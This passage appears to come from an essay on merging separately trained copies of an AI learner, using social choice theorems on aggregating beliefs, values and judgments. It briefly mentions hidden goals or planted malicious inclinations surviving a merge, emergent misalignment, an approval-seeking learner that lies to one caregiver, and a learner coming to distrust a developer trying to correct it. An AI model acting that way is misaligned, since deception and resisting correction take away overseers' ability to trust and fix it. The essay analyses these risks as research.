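Mongin's general result is that a group that chooses by expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must adopt the preferences of one member, whom economists call a dictator. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no solution exists unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. The proofs assume that the members' beliefs and values are sufficiently independent of one another, and solutions can exist where they aren't.

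It is debatable whether a merged learner should respect this kind of agreement. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each lacks information that another has. Suppose one of five children, four girls and a boy called Tom, broke a window. One copy has learned that it was Ann, Beth or Tom, and another that it was Cara, Dee or Tom. Each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a girl did it, but their combined information shows that it was Tom. A learner with the experience of both copies should overrule their unanimous opinion, which it couldn't do by averaging their conclusions.

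Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, showed how to combine a group's beliefs and values by weakening the unanimity requirement. The group adds up its members' utilities but takes a geometric average of their probabilities, which means multiplying them, taking the root and rescaling. Dietrich proved that, given continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity, only rules of this kind let a group both choose by expected utility and learn from new evidence by Bayes' rule.

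The example of the friend shows why the geometric average is needed. Suppose new evidence makes the odds of punishment nine times higher. The strict copy's probability rises from 90% to 98.8%, and the permissive copy's rises from 10% to 50%. The ordinary average of these updated probabilities is 74%. But if the developer averages the original probabilities first, getting 50%, and then shows the merged learner the evidence, the result is 90%. The geometric average gives 90% in either order.

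This is the same operation as the odds calculation that approximates a merge of nearby copies, but the resemblance is only partial. A merge averages the scores behind a model's choices of words, and these scores already combine what the model expects with what it values. For example, a learner avoids confessing equally strongly whether it sees a 10% chance of a result ten times as bad as a scolding or a 50% chance of one twice as bad.

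In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin found that the impossibility disappears when the value of an outcome can depend on the circumstances without restriction, but that nobody can then tell from an agent's choices what it believes. A merged network could likewise make orderly choices without a clear division between its values and its beliefs. It would then be hard for a developer to know whether to correct a bad choice by giving the network better information or better values.

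### Judgments that contradict one another

Values also have to fit the reasons for them. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
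| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise, and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In another example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each reason for doing so, yet all three oppose it.

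List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal influence, and settles each question in the same way, looking only at the views on that question. No such rule can guarantee a consistent result for a set of connected questions like these. A group has to relax one of these conditions or risk inconsistency. It could, for example, vote only on the premises and let them decide the conclusion.

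Majority judgments can still be consistent if the members disagree simply enough. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) showed that they are consistent if the members can be arranged in one line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member. The three judges can't be arranged this way, but three copies that differ only in how strict they are might be.

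A merged model could make the same mistake as the judges when asked about a child who broke a rule. It might say that the rule applied and that the child broke it knowingly, but then deny that the child knowingly broke a rule that applied. A developer who asked only one of these questions would not notice the contradiction.

### Why averaging weights follows none of these rules

Harsanyi's rule needs each copy's utilities, Dietrich's also needs its probabilities, and List and Pettit's problem concerns judgments on individual propositions. A network doesn't store utilities, probabilities or judgments separately. Each weight contributes to many answers, and the merge formula treats a weight that affects an expectation about teachers the same way as one that affects a concern for friends.

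The merge formula also has no step that checks for agreement or contradiction. Adikari and colleagues' equal merge of two cheetah networks was far worse by both teachers' standards than another mixture, so it failed even the weak requirement that a group should not choose what all its members consider worse. The theorems show that consistent parent models don't guarantee a consistent result, even under rules designed for the purpose, but they don't prove that a merged model must be incoherent. A developer would therefore have to test for coherence or train for it after the merge.

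### Sutton's warning and Patel's forecast

In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how the many copies of a learning AI could pool their knowledge. Sutton expected large savings from sharing, since one AI could learn something once and pass it on by copying.

Later in the conversation, Sutton raised the harder case of an AI that uses spare computing power to send a copy to study something on the other side of the planet and report back. Sutton wasn't sure whether the original could reincorporate the copy or the copy would have changed too much. Even if it could, absorbing what the copy had learned might be dangerous, because it could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and change the original. "You can lose your mind this way," Sutton said, and predicted that protection against such corruption would become a major concern.

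Emergent misalignment supports part of this warning, since it gives copies malicious tendencies nobody intended. But the danger depends on the method used to merge the copy into the original. Plain averaging would usually weaken a hidden goal that only one of the two models has, while a method such as RAM would preserve more of it.

Sutton also doubted that an AI needs much help from other agents. The board-game program AlphaZero became stronger than its predecessor by dropping human knowledge and learning entirely from its own play. This argument is weaker for values than for games, because a program can check for itself whether it won but has no similarly clear way to check whether it is too strict.

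Patel is more optimistic about the engineering. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicts that AI systems will keep learning from their work and update their weights as they do. The essay argues that written notes won't be enough, just as a series of first-time saxophone students who can only leave notes for the next one will never produce a student who plays well at the first attempt. It concedes that pooling many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one, but predicts that developers will solve this too.

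Patel gives commercial reasons why companies would want continual learning, such as the value of experience from millions of users, but no method for pooling that experience. Merging and distillation have worked with specialist skills, so the forecast is plausible for skills. It is much less secure for values, for which developers have no agreed score to optimize. The essay raises the question of how developers would stop users from planting a malicious inclination in the shared model. According to the essay, there also appears to be little research on keeping a model's character stable through constant updates.

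It also predicts that AI minds will become more diverse as they learn from different experience. If so, pooling would become both more valuable and harder, because copies with more varied experience have more to teach one another and are more likely to disagree.

### Copies that share a reward

The copies in most merging experiments share their starting weights but have no common standard for judging what they learn later. A chat model's weights reflect the rewards used in its training, but the model stops receiving them when that training ends. Animals keep such a standard, which in Sutton's account is roughly to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Sutton also holds that a good learner should get some reward for understanding its surroundings better.

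Sutton describes a learning agent as having four parts:

- a policy, which chooses what to do
- a value function, which predicts how well things will go
- a perceptual system, which works out what situation the agent is in
- a model of the world, which predicts what each action will lead to

Experience can change all four while the reward stays the same. Copies with a common reward would therefore have the same ultimate standard for a good result, but their expectations, attention and habits could still differ.

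Suppose the reward is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. After each confession, the copy moves its estimate V of what confessing is worth a small step α towards the reward r that it received:

new V = V + α(r − V)

V approaches +1 with the permissive caregiver, who welcomes confessions, approaches −1 with the strict caregiver, and fluctuates around 0 with the inconsistent one. The three copies have only learned different facts about what brings approval, even though they seem to have opposite values. Averaging their estimates gives 0, which is wrong for two of the three households. A learner that had all their experience and could recognize who was listening would keep a separate estimate for each caregiver.

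A common reward would remove some of the obstacles to combining the copies. Their values would be on the same scale, which would solve the problem of choosing weights in Harsanyi's sum. If their utilities are identical, they also fall under the exception to Mongin's impossibility result. Further experience could also settle disagreements between them, because the merged learner could try confessing and see what happened.

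This argument has limits. The rewards may not be identical, because each copy is rewarded for approval of itself, so two copies with the same drive conflict when they seek the same person's attention. The merged learner may also never collect the evidence it needs, for example if its policy is to hide every mistake. People presumably share most of their innate drives and still grow up with very different values.

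A shared reward can still be a bad one. A learner that cares only about approval would learn to confess to one caregiver and lie to another. Once the three copies had pooled their experience, they would all agree on this policy. Their values would be coherent, but whether they were good would depend on what else the developer had built into the reward.

### The best and worst cases for the three caregivers

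In the best case, the learner's basic values are fairly settled before the developer copies it. The caregivers agree that the learner should tell the truth and not hurt people, and they differ mainly in how firmly they enforce this. The copies can then be ordered roughly from lenient to strict, as List's condition requires. Much of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether people who escape punishment break more rules later.

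The developer keeps the periods of separate training short, gives each copy some time with the other caregivers, and records who was present at every incident. After merging the copies, the developer trains the merged model on cases where the three upbringings conflict. The model might then be firm about dangerous breaches, relaxed about small ones, and suspicious of an authority only when it had behaved erratically. This result would come mostly from the shared experience and the later training, though averaging would provide a good starting point.

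In the worst case, the copies train separately for a long time and end up with the rotated priorities in the table above, each copy equally sure of all its priorities. The merged learner tells hurtful truths, disobeys orders when obeying would hurt people's feelings, and lies when ordered to. Each choice looks defensible by itself, so a reviewer who reads the answers one at a time finds little to object to. A test that pools answers over many wordings might even produce a neat ranking of the three values, as such a test did for most of the models Wasson and colleagues studied.

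The third caregiver taught that authorities can be unreliable. Because only one copy learned this, merging might weaken the lesson until the learner trusted everyone. If the developer strengthened it to prevent this, the learner might come to distrust authorities who had given it no reason to, including the developer trying to correct it.
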